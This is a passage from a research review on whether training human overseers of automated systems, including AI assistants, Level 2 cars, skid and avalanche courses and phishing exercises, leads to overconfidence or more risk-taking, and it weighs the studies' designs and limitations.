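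Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. The doctors might have done just as badly if a senior colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses, and then we would learn little from the result about how people treat machines in particular. This is a good reason to be careful with the term "automation bias", and a third group of doctors who received the same errors from a person would have tested it. The practical worry remains, because a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes has a problem when they miss them, whatever the psychological reason.

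A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that trained doctors can do better with help. It included 72 AI-trained doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Here too, every participant was trained, as were all 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*.

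Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) also had no untrained comparison group in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. They gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case, first alone and then with a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, so the students could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. Overseers with the same problem would give their employer unreliable advice on whether the AI was ready for more work.

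### Knowledge and overconfidence

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that people who know more about AI tend to be more overconfident. In its first study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Participants with higher scores on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, had similar results.

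Most participants rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. They often copied the question in and accepted the answer, which gave them little chance to notice mistakes.

Fernandes and colleagues found a correlation between AI literacy and overconfidence, but they did not teach anyone about AI, and the correlation could have arisen in several ways. Their questionnaire measured how literate people considered themselves, and people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their test scores. Confident people may be quicker to try new technology and so learn more about it. Heavy users may know more about AI and also be used to accepting its answers. If any of these explanations is right, teaching a cautious person about AI would not necessarily make that person overconfident.

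Puppart and Aru came closer to testing whether training makes people overconfident, because they chose at random which pupils read the full text. Those pupils rated their confidence in their answers at 3.58 on average on a five-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 3.67. These ratings show no sign that training made the pupils overconfident, but the text took only four minutes to read, and a 20-hour course with a certificate might affect people differently.

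### Handing over more work

None of these experiments measured whether training makes people want to use AI more. Surveys suggest that knowledge could have the opposite effect. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used cross-country data and six further studies, and found that people who know less about AI are typically more interested in having it do tasks. Tully and colleagues argue that this is because AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, especially when it does something that seems to require human qualities. They warn companies that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal.

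A course that makes AI seem less magical could therefore make overseers less willing to expand its role. A study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues, which Puppart and Aru cite, fits this idea. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. These findings are also correlations, so they are no better as evidence about training than the correlation between literacy and overconfidence. They are compatible with that correlation, because someone who knows a lot about AI might use it for fewer tasks and still overestimate how well those tasks go.

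In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 US adults to watch a video on the history of AI or work through a tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. An AI then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel. The odds that it succeeded were 42 per cent lower for people who had done the tutorial. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups.

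Fan and colleagues also asked participants, in an optional question, when they would and wouldn't use AI. People who had done the tutorial were a little more likely to name generating content as a suitable use (53.3 per cent against 49.5) and less likely to name finding information (44.4 against 50.5). The differences are small and may be due to chance. If they are real, education might change which uses people accept rather than how many, and measuring only general trust would not reveal that.

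*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* summarises an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read instructions about AI delegated decisions to it 14.1 percentage points more often. This is the result closest to a riskier deployment, but the AI improved participants' performance on average, and they may have been too reluctant to use it before. To find out whether education makes people delegate too much, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with an AI that does worse than the participants.

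*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* is a plan for an experiment with programmers. It predicts that those who understand AI will take less of its bad advice than other programmers, but more of its good advice afterwards. They should realise that a mistake can result from information missing from the prompt, while the others would blame the model and stop listening to it. If this is right, trained overseers may be quicker to put an AI back into use after a failure. That would be an advantage if missing information had caused the failure, but a danger if they had explained away a deeper fault.

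In nearly all the other experiments, people judged one piece of advice at a time, and the researchers decided how much the AI did. The Estonian pupils, for example, could not choose to let ChatGPT handle the easy puzzles unchecked. Puppart and Aru could have measured this choice by offering each pupil 20 more puzzles after the first eight, with ChatGPT's answers filled in and a prize for a high score. They could then have asked how many answers the pupil wanted to check before handing them in. If the pupils who had read the full text had checked fewer and lost more marks as a result, that would have been a small but direct sign of the effect. Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar choice when they decide how closely to watch the road.

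## Experiments with drivers who supervise partly automated cars

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed on a motorway, but the driver has to watch the road and take over the moment the system fails. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Supervising it is much like supervising an AI, because the system works nearly all the time and the driver has to stay alert for rare failures. Lapses in attention can be fatal, as in 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed a pedestrian.

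If training leads people to accept more risk, the effect should be easy to see in drivers, because the same person takes the training, decides whether to make a phone call while the car steers, and enjoys the extra freedom. But unlike most AI overseers, drivers risk their own lives.

### One car, two descriptions

Singer and Jenness (2020) tested how training affects people who have never driven a partly automated car. Their study, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, was for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. They randomly assigned 90 drivers to six groups of 15. Half learned about a system called "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save them.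 Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise, and everyone drove the same 2018 Cadillac with its logos covered. Within each half, a third read a brochure, a third watched a video of about seven minutes, and a third sat in the passenger seat while a researcher demonstrated the system on a motorway.

The two versions differed greatly in tone. The limits brochure warned that the system "does not work reliably in all conditions", while the capabilities brochure called it "a powerful self-driving feature". In the limits video, the driver rested her hands on her lap near the wheel. In the capabilities video, she put them behind her head and smiled, and the narrator hurried through the warnings in a flat voice.

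After the training, the drivers filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a motorway in Maryland with a researcher beside them, and filled in another questionnaire. Before the drive, 88 of the 90 correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Nearly all of them would have passed an employer's test of whether they understood their job, but the capabilities group was willing to take more risks. The first four rows of the table show how many drivers said, before the drive, that they would be more willing to do something with the system than without it. The last two show what they did on the road.

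| | Training stressed limits | Training stressed capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to make a hand-held phone call | 13% | 45% |
| More willing to make a hands-free phone call | 36% | 62% |
| More willing to eat | 27% | 65% |
| More willing to drive faster than usual | 2% | 7% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |

The capabilities group also had more false beliefs. All the drivers had learned that the system responds only to vehicles in front, but 42 per cent of the capabilities group expected it to avoid a car moving over from the next lane, compared with 4 per cent of the limits group.

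Singer and Jenness are slightly generous when they write that neither version left out important safety information or contained anything false. In the sample passages they print, only the limits version tells drivers not to use a hand-held device, and "self-driving" is a term that Singer and Jenness reserve for more advanced cars. The missing instruction could explain part of the difference in hand-held calls, but it doesn't obviously explain the even larger difference in eating. So emphasis and tone seem to have changed how much risk drivers would accept, even though the facts were nearly the same.

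The effect on safety is less clear. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so drivers who took their hands off the wheel were not misusing it. The capabilities group didn't drive noticeably faster either. Average speeds in the six groups ranged from 58.1 to 60.4 miles per hour, on a road with a limit of 60.

Before the drive, Singer and Jenness asked participants 37 questions about driving situations, possible collisions and willingness to take risks. The capabilities group was reliably more confident or more willing on 19 of them, whereas chance alone would produce about two such differences. The answers are not independent, because people who are confident about one situation tend to be confident about similar ones, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

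### Brochure, video or demonstration

Drivers who had seen the system demonstrated kept their feet away from the pedals 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those who had read the brochure and 49 per cent for those who had watched the video. Early in the drive they also kept their hands away from the wheel more, 82 per cent of the time compared with 67 per cent for the brochure group and 65 per cent for the video group, but that difference could be due to chance.

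Near the end of the road, the system reached the edge of its mapped area. It beeped, flashed a red light on the steering wheel and handed back control without advance notice. Singer and Jenness had usable response times for 73 drivers, 58 of whom took the wheel within four seconds. Drivers who had seen the demonstration were the least likely to respond that quickly.

This result is less reliable than the one about feet. It barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Singer and Jenness chose the four-second cut-off partly from the distribution of response times. The researcher in the passenger seat could also tell slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for that instruction.

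The emphasis of the training made no reliable difference to the four-second result. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the experiment nevertheless reports that the capabilities group was more likely to take longer than five seconds. The figures were 23 per cent for that group and 6 per cent for the limits group, but Singer and Jenness report no statistical test at that cut-off.

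One possible reason the demonstration made people more relaxed than the video is that they had already spent about six miles in the car while the system worked well. A demonstration teaches people about the system, but it also gives them an experience of success, which can make them feel safer than they are. This is also a common worry about skid courses for drivers. A course for AI overseers might have the same effect if the instructor shows the system handling one case after another, but it might not if the overseers practice on cases where the system fails.

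These differences barely showed in the answers drivers gave before setting off. The demonstration group was not generally more mistaken about what the system could do. All 15 who saw the limits version knew that the system could not detect vehicles to the side or behind. The demonstration group also found their training more useful for learning to switch the system on than the video group did. So an organisation that judged courses by a quiz and a feedback form could choose the one that leaves people least ready to step in.

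### What half an hour of smooth driving did

Driving the car made people more confident, including about things it couldn't do. The share who wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27 to 62 per cent in the limits group and from 56 to 67 per cent in the capabilities group. The drivers had little chance to discover this mistake on the road. Singer and Jenness suggest that the drivers may have extended a generally good impression of the drive to situations they had never met.

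The drive undid some of the caution that the limits training had taught. Before the drive, the capabilities group was more confident than the limits group about all eight possible collisions in the questionnaire. Afterwards it was reliably more confident about only three, mainly because the limits group had become more confident. Anyone who measured overseers' confidence a few months after a course would have trouble separating the effect of the course from the effect of months in which nothing went wrong.

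The experiment has two larger gaps. Like the trials with AI-trained doctors, it had no untrained group, so it can only compare one kind of training with another. Singer and Jenness also asked the drivers to use the system for as much of the route as they were comfortable with, and all six groups used it for 92 to 93 per cent of the drive. The drivers' choices would have been much more like a decision about deployment if they had chosen freely between driving themselves and using the system, in rain or on busier roads. The drivers were also new to the car, which was from 2018, so experienced drivers of today's cars may behave differently.

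### Raising trust before the drive

In a German simulator experiment that Singer and Jenness summarise, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) used different introductions to raise or lower drivers' trust. The car was a more advanced Level 3 vehicle, which drives itself under limited conditions and may ask the driver to take over. Drivers given the trust-raising introduction spent more time looking at a side task and were slower to take over in an emergency. Six of them crashed, while none of the drivers given the trust-lowering introduction did.

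Looking away is less of a fault at Level 3, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road all the time, but the crashes are harder to excuse. The introductions may also have differed in more than their wording. According to *Driver Research*, a blog post by FAAC, a company that sells training simulators, the drivers given the trust-lowering introduction also had a near-collision during their practice drive. That scare alone could have made them watch the road more closely, so the experiment is stronger evidence that trust affects attention than that the wording of an introduction does.

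### What drivers remember

Beggiato and Krems (2013) followed drivers for longer. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead. The first description was correct, the second left out the system's problems, and the third added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks while also doing a visual task.

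Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that the correctly informed drivers did less of the side task in situations where the system might fail. Drivers who had read the flattering description did so only after the system had failed once. In this experiment, training about the system's limits led drivers to take less risk in those situations.

Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, but it fell among those who had read the flattering description and then met problems they had not expected. Failures did not lower trust if drivers knew about them in advance. This effect could help or harm AI oversight. Overseers who expect some errors won't abandon a useful system after the first one, but they may also accept plans to expand it that a less prepared colleague would have opposed.

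Over the three drives, all groups' beliefs moved towards the correct description. That seems to contradict the Maryland experiment, where false beliefs grew. The results probably differ because the simulator drivers experienced the system's failures and the Maryland drivers rarely did. AI overseers who learn about a rare but serious failure, and then don't see one for a year, are more like the Maryland drivers.

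Drivers may also forget the warning. In a second study in the thesis, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust levelled off at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. They tended to forget limits that the manual described but they never experienced, so Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of them periodically. A single course would probably not be enough for overseers of AI either, and some of the risk they accept later may come from forgetting what they learned.

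### Trials with an untrained group

In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues divided 47 drivers into three groups. One had no training, one learned about situations in which the automation would not work, and one learned about the driver's responsibility while using it. All of them drove a simulator with a monitor that reminded them to watch the road. They also had a side task, and the car had to slow down eight times to avoid a collision.

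Drivers who had learned about their responsibility took fewer glances of three seconds or more at the side task than either of the other groups. Drivers choose how long to look away, so this is direct evidence against the idea that training always leads to more risk-taking. However, drivers who had learned about the system's limits took over more slowly than drivers with no training.

Slower takeovers may or may not be a sign of risk compensation. Drivers with a list of limits in mind may have relaxed whenever nothing on the list was in sight, which would fit the theory. Or they may have lost time working out whether the situation was on the list. With about 16 people in each group, the result could also be due to chance. Still, it is a problem for the many courses that mostly list what the system can't do.

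In the Maryland study, the materials that stressed the system's limits also stressed the driver's responsibility, so Singer and Jenness could not tell which of the two had kept drivers more cautious. The simulator trial suggests that it was mainly the emphasis on responsibility.

An earlier comparison, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), found less difference between the two kinds of training. ADAS are advanced driver assistance systems, such as automatic steering and cruise control. Both kinds of training lowered drivers' trust in situations where the systems may not work, as a good course should, and led to similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the systems.

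Interviews in DeGuzman's (2023) thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, suggest that learning about the systems' limits can also make drivers who have never used them less interested in trying them. Drivers who leave a system off avoid the risk of being slow to take over from it. If the same happens in workplaces, a course on an AI's failings could make overseers worse at catching errors and still reduce harm, because fewer of them would want to use the AI. In DeGuzman's survey of drivers who already had such a system, knowledge of its limits had no significant effect on trust or on how much they intended to rely on it.

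More recent work has mostly compared one kind of training with another. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, ran two experiments on what a course should contain and how to teach it. In the second, 60 people learned from a video or in a real car, either by watching a demonstration or by practising. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), they answered questions about the systems before and after the training but drove the simulator only afterwards. This design can show how much they learned, but not whether the training changed the risks they took.

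Outside experiments, many drivers never take a course. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* reports an on-road experiment that tested whether drivers would use the training materials they were offered. At a workshop described in the foundation's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2024), experts suggested rewarding training, for example with insurance benefits for drivers who become "certified" on their own cars. Such a scheme would provide far more data than any simulator, but careful drivers might be the first to sign up. An insurer that simply compared the crashes of certified and uncertified drivers could then mistake the effect of those drivers' existing caution for an effect of certification.

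## Field studies of safety training

The effect of a driving course is easier to judge when the course is compulsory, because careless drivers have to take it along with careful ones. Several Nordic countries made new drivers practise on slippery roads, and researchers then counted the crashes. These studies measure harm on real roads, which simulator studies can't do, but most contain little evidence of what happened between the course and the crash.

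Evidence that a course raised confidence does not show that it raised risk-taking or harm, though people often treat it as if it did. A confident driver may still drive slowly. A driver who speeds up after a course may crash no more often than before, if the course taught enough skill. Crashes can also rise without anyone deciding to take more risk, for instance because trainees attempt a manoeuvre they learned badly.

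### Skid courses in Norway and Finland

In the 1980s, Norwegians who finished their basic driver training received a preliminary licence and had to take two more courses within two years, one on driving in the dark and one on slippery roads. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, measured their accident risk after each course. The risk on icy roads rose by 23 per cent after the slippery-road course, while the risk in darkness fell by 37 per cent after the night course. Both effects lasted a couple of years and appeared only among men.

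The night course is evidence against the view that training in general makes drivers reckless. If taking any course made men drive more boldly, their risk should have risen after the night course too. Norway also taught slippery-road and night driving during basic training, and Glad found that this had no effect on accidents. So the content and timing of a course seem to matter more than simply having taken one.

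One plausible explanation is that a skid course makes ice seem less dangerous by teaching people how to get out of trouble, while a night course mostly shows them how little they can see. Crash figures can't confirm this, because they can't separate risk compensation, such as driving faster on ice or going out on more icy days, from a failure of teaching, where the men drove exactly as before but botched the manoeuvres they had learned.

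In a later Norwegian study, Christensen and Glad (1996) tried harder to rule out other causes. They examined a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles in three ways. First, they compared drivers who had taken the course with drivers who hadn't, and found a significantly higher accident risk among the trained drivers. That comparison could mislead if the trained drivers had more dangerous jobs. Second, they compared each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry roads, since a more dangerous job should raise both. Third, they used a statistical model to predict accidents from several factors, including whether the driver had taken the course.

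The second and third methods also pointed to an increase, but it could have been due to chance. Christensen and Glad conclude that the course did not lower the risk and may or may not have raised it. All three methods were applied to the same course, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

Finland added a compulsory skid course to its driver training in 1990. In a much larger study, researchers there sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed in 1989, before the change, and half in 1990. Of these drivers, 74.7 per cent replied, reporting how much they had driven and what accidents they had had. The new training made no difference to accidents on slippery roads, for men or women.

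The researchers also questioned 1,300 drivers from the two years, first right after they got their licences and again six months to a year later. Those with the new training were more confident in their skills and less afraid of driving on slippery roads. Drivers' own reports therefore suggest that the Finnish course raised confidence without raising harm. The researchers argued that confidence need not make people less safe, because safety depends on how they use their skills and for what purpose.

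One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups drove in partly different winters, so a mild winter for one of them could have hidden an effect. Another is that it doesn't show whether the drivers' confidence changed how they drove. Accidents would have stayed the same if the course taught them nothing useful and they drove as before, but also if it made them better at handling ice and they offset 100 per cent of the gain by driving faster. A regulator who wants to improve the course needs to know which happened, because better teaching would help in the first case but achieve little in the second.

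Some later accounts make the results sound more uniform than they are. International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training* reports that a short compulsory skid course in Finland also led to more crashes, but the study of 41,000 drivers did not find an increase. A more careful account, *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, says that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it.

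Training can also increase harm by getting people onto the road sooner. Teenagers who take a driving course may get their licences earlier than those who don't, and one analysis that counted this extra driving found that the trained group had more crashes per person. Some places have let young drivers leave the restrictions of a learner's licence early if they complete a course, which has raised crash rates. This could happen even if the teenagers didn't become overconfident, because the authorities relaxed a safeguard on the strength of the training. A hospital would be doing the same if it sent out more reports unread once its radiologists had taken a course.

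### Learning a skill or learning its limits

The Swedish researcher Nils Petter Gregersen measured whether skid-course trainees overrated themselves, which early research on the courses had not done. His experiment, published in 1996, involved 53 learner drivers at a practice area in Stockholm, where a device called a Skid Car simulated a slippery road. He randomly divided the learners into two groups and gave each group 30 minutes of training.

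The first group received *skill training*, which was meant to make them as good as possible at braking and steering around an obstacle in a critical situation. The second group received *insight training*, which used the same kind of situation to show them that their ability to brake and avoid an obstacle might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, both groups estimated how well they would do on a driving test and then took it.

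The learners who spent half an hour trying to master the manoeuvre gave themselves higher estimates than the others did, but performed no better. The training apparently raised their confidence without improving their skill. A longer course might have increased both. With 53 learners, the test could have missed a modest difference in skill, but that would not explain why the groups' estimates differed.

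Gregersen did not follow the learners onto the road, so the experiment did not measure how fast they later drove or how often they crashed. It also had no untrained group, so skill training may have raised the learners' opinion of themselves, insight training may have lowered it, or both may have happened. The experiment does show that two lessons on the same emergency can produce different levels of overconfidence, much as the two descriptions of one Cadillac did in Maryland.

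SWOV uses a similar idea to explain the failure of skid courses. Correcting a skid takes complex and sometimes counterintuitive actions, which a short course can't make automatic. But trainees believe they have mastered them and take more risks than drivers who never took the course. Gregersen's experiment supports the claim that trainees overestimate their skill, but the claim that they take more risks rests mainly on the crash figures, which have other possible explanations.

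The instructors may not have wanted their students to leave with that belief. *Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996) compared what instructors and students in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden thought the courses were for, and whether they put more weight on anticipating danger or on handling the car. Their views conflicted. An instructor can spend a day explaining why drivers should slow down before a bend, and the students may mainly remember sliding on a wet track and straightening the car.

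If skill training makes drivers overconfident, the obvious remedy is to teach them insight. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017) argues for this approach, saying that training in self-awareness and in accepting only low levels of risk can reduce young drivers' crash rates. *Optimism Bias*, a paper on drivers who overrate themselves, calls the evidence on ways to reduce overconfidence "limited and conflicting" but considers insight training the most promising method.

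Real courses have had mixed results. According to SWOV, a Dutch course built on these ideas improved drivers' attitudes, self-assessment and acceptance of risk at one training site and made all three worse at the other. Beliefs about whether the approach worked, presumably the instructors', seem to have contributed to the difference. After Finland introduced a compulsory second course for new drivers, their crash risk did not fall in the first year and a half. Crashes may have fallen in Austria, which makes new drivers come back six times in two years, but the research was weak. For experienced drivers, a large review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical and safety studies, found that further training did not reduce crashes, although some companies with many drivers may have had success with insight courses.

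Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) studied a Norwegian anti-skid course that tried to tailor its teaching to students' attitudes. It sorted 169 driving students into sensation seekers, risky drivers, responsible drivers and safety seekers. The researchers found no significant effect on accidents, confidence, attitudes or behaviour, only a weak hint of an effect on accident risk. The study was much too small to establish whether the course works. If one in ten students had an accident in the first year, there would have been only about 17 accidents to compare.

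First-aid courses might act as a kind of insight training, even if they aren't designed to. Trainees spend the day thinking about burns and severed fingers, and some may go back to work more careful, although knowing what to do after an accident could also make accidents seem less frightening. If some do become more careful, teaching people to cope with harm does not necessarily make them more willing to risk it. This may be because learning first aid, unlike learning to control a skid, doesn't make people feel that they can work faster.

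### Avalanche courses

Skiers who leave the marked slopes decide for themselves how much danger to accept, and they rarely learn how close they came to an avalanche. On 12 January 1993, three skiers left the ski area at Vail, Colorado, despite a warning from the ski patrol. They had just finished a two-day avalanche course and were confident they could find safe snow. They chose a steep gully loaded with wind-blown snow and triggered an avalanche that killed one of them.

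McCammon (2000) tells this story in *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States* and then asks whether it is typical. The study covers 344 accidents in which the victims' training was known. For each one, McCammon counted up to seven signs of danger, such as recent avalanches nearby or a high official warning level, and up to six precautions, such as carrying a shovel or crossing a slope one at a time. The accident's "risk quotient" was the number of danger signs divided by one plus the number of precautions. The table gives the median scores and the quotients calculated from them.

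| Highest training in the group | Danger signs | Precautions | Risk quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Aware of avalanches, no course | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Basic course of one or two days | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Advanced training and years of experience | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Groups with basic training exposed themselves to more danger than any other groups, including those who knew nothing about avalanches. But they also took twice as many precautions as the untrained groups, so their overall risk was lower. Had they faced only as much danger as the untrained groups, their quotient would have been about 0.66. By that arithmetic, the extra danger cancelled about 45 per cent of the safety that the precautions could have brought them. This is consistent with partial risk compensation.

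The arithmetic depends heavily on the formula, which gives a shovel the same weight as a plan, even though a shovel helps to dig someone out and does not prevent the avalanche. The groups also differed in more than training. McCammon points out that the trained skiers were probably better at their sport and keener on steep slopes. Some may have judged a slope safe because they had been on it the previous weekend without incident.

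The largest problem is that everyone in the sample had been in an accident. If a course teaches people to avoid trouble on moderately dangerous slopes, the trained skiers who still get caught will mostly be those who went somewhere very dangerous. Trained victims will then look reckless even if the course made every skier safer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the advanced groups took the most precautions and had faced no more danger than the untrained. Still, nobody can learn from accident victims alone how trained skiers behave on trips without accidents.

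*Keeping pace with human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Myksvoll and colleagues, 2026) reports that most people caught in avalanches they triggered themselves had some safety training. That would be worrying if few skiers were trained. But if nine in ten people on those slopes had taken a course, we should expect most of those caught to be trained, even if the course were excellent.

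Studies that follow skiers who were not in accidents avoid this problem. *Combining GPS tracking and survey data to better understand travel behavior* (Sykes, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2020) tracked 136 people by GPS after they left a Montana ski area through its boundary. Those with formal avalanche education travelled further from the boundary before skiing down, and skiers who went further spent more time in complex avalanche terrain. *Tracking decision-making of backcountry users using GPS tracks and participant surveys* (Hendrikx, Johnson and Mannberg, 2022) analysed 770 recorded trips and found that skiers who called themselves experts had more avalanche education and more exposure to dangerous terrain.

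These records show what people did, which is a big advantage over questionnaires, but they don't show that education led anyone to ski more remote slopes. A skier who already plans to spend the winter on such slopes has a good reason to take a course first, and would have gone there anyway. The same could happen in AI oversight if the organisations with the boldest plans for their AI also train the most staff. Training would then correlate with riskier deployments even if no course had changed a decision.

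In *The Impact of Avalanche Education on Risk Perception, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, Greene, Hendrikx and Johnson (2022) questioned the same 184 skiers and snowboarders before and after a course with ten hours of teaching in Montana. Participants saw seven photographs of slopes, with details of steepness and snow, and said how dangerous each slope was, how sure they were, and whether they would ski it.

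After the course, people judged the risky and uncertain slopes more dangerous and the safe ones safer. They said they were less willing to ski the uncertain slopes, and there was some evidence that they became more willing to ski the safe ones. Their confidence in their judgements rose a great deal, most of all among women, novices and people who disliked risk. If the course had simply made people overconfident, we would expect them to have become more willing to ski the uncertain slopes.

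Among people who saw the same danger in a slope, those who felt surer of their judgement were more willing to ski it. Confidence may therefore make people more willing to take the risk, while better knowledge of the danger makes them less willing. Knowledge seems to have had the larger effect in this course, but a course that raised confidence as much and taught less could have left people more willing to ski.

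The skiers answered the second questionnaire only a few days after the course, the study had no untrained comparison group, and nobody checked whether the skiers later skied the way they said they would. Greene and colleagues add that education may let people spend more time in avalanche country. The extra trips could cancel the gain in safety, and a questionnaire about one slope at a time can't count them.

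### Phishing exercises at work

Office workers who check their email resemble AI overseers more than skiers do. Like overseers, they go through many items, nearly all harmless, and have to notice the rare one that isn't. In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email that seems to come from a colleague or a bank, and tries to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers use embedded training, in which they send workers fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one.

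Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested phishing training on more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Over 15 months, each employee received eight fake phishing emails during normal work. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for one. This half clicked on the fake emails 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, 27 per cent more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

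In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that a false sense of security may explain the extra clicks. Employees may have thought the page had just blocked a real attack, or they may have trusted the company's defences in general.

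This large experiment, which included an untrained group, is the best field evidence that safety training can make people behave less safely because they feel protected. The link between feeling protected and clicking is still a guess, because the researchers did not report that the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked more. Most people who click on a phishing email don't think they are taking a risk, so the extra clicks may reflect less attention rather than a decision to accept more danger. The emails were simulated, so the study measured no actual harm.

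In a follow-up at a partner company, described in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake phishing emails to 4,554 people over six weeks and interviewed 25 about what they had understood. One person mistook the training page for "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us". Another was sure they had never received a real phishing email at work, and had failed two of the three tests. A third claimed to have known the emails were bad and opened them anyway. This last case fits risk compensation well, since the person saw the risk and thought it had become harmless. But the interviewees were volunteers, and a few remarks can't show how common such thinking is.

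This time, employees who had received training did better on later emails than those who had not. But a message that threatened consequences for failing helped at least as much, though it didn't explain how to spot phishing. The researchers conclude that the training helped by reminding employees to watch for phishing. The employees they interviewed already knew the warning signs but had missed them because they were busy.

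In the first study, employees who saw a short warning above suspicious emails clicked about two thirds less often than those who saw none. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better. A warning appears while a person is deciding whether to click, whereas a training page appears after the mistake, and the next fake email may be two months away.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent trial, found a small benefit from training. It followed over 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system for eight months. Employees were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, who saw only an error message when they clicked a link in a fake phishing email. On average, the trained groups fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the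 control group. The failure rate varied far more with the choice of email. In the control group, 1.6 per cent of people fell for one about an Outlook password, and 31 per cent for one about holiday rules.

More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19 per cent less likely to fail later. Among people given static pages, the odds of failing rose by 18.5 per cent with each additional lesson they completed.

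Employees saw a lesson only after falling for an email, so anyone who had completed three lessons had already failed three times. The second figure therefore doesn't prove that more training makes people careless. Ho and colleagues adjusted for past failures, but an adjustment can't fully separate a lesson's effect from the habits of people who fail often. The benefit of the interactive lessons may have a similar explanation, because people willing to answer every question may also read their email more carefully. The random assignment supports the figure of 1.7 points much better than it supports either of these results.

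Studies without an untrained group tend to report more favourable results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that employees' susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 per cent within six to eight months of regular exercises and immediate feedback. The whole workforce of over 1,300 people took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. If the later emails were easier to recognise, susceptibility would have fallen without any learning, and the range from 1.6 to 31 per cent in California shows how large such an effect can be. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, a large reproduction of earlier work, Rozema and Davis (2025) accounted for the difficulty of the emails and found the training ineffective.

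Of the two trials that compared trained and untrained staff for many months, one points to a clear harm from training and the other to a slight benefit. A false sense of security could reasonably explain the harm, but embedded training can't always produce one, or the Californian staff would probably have got worse too.

### When skills fade

A course can also fail because people forget it. In earlier research reviewed by Ho and colleagues, people did better on security quizzes right after training, but their scores fell back to the pre-training level after four or five months, and in one study after one month. An employer who saw mistakes rise again over those months might mistake forgetting for overconfidence.

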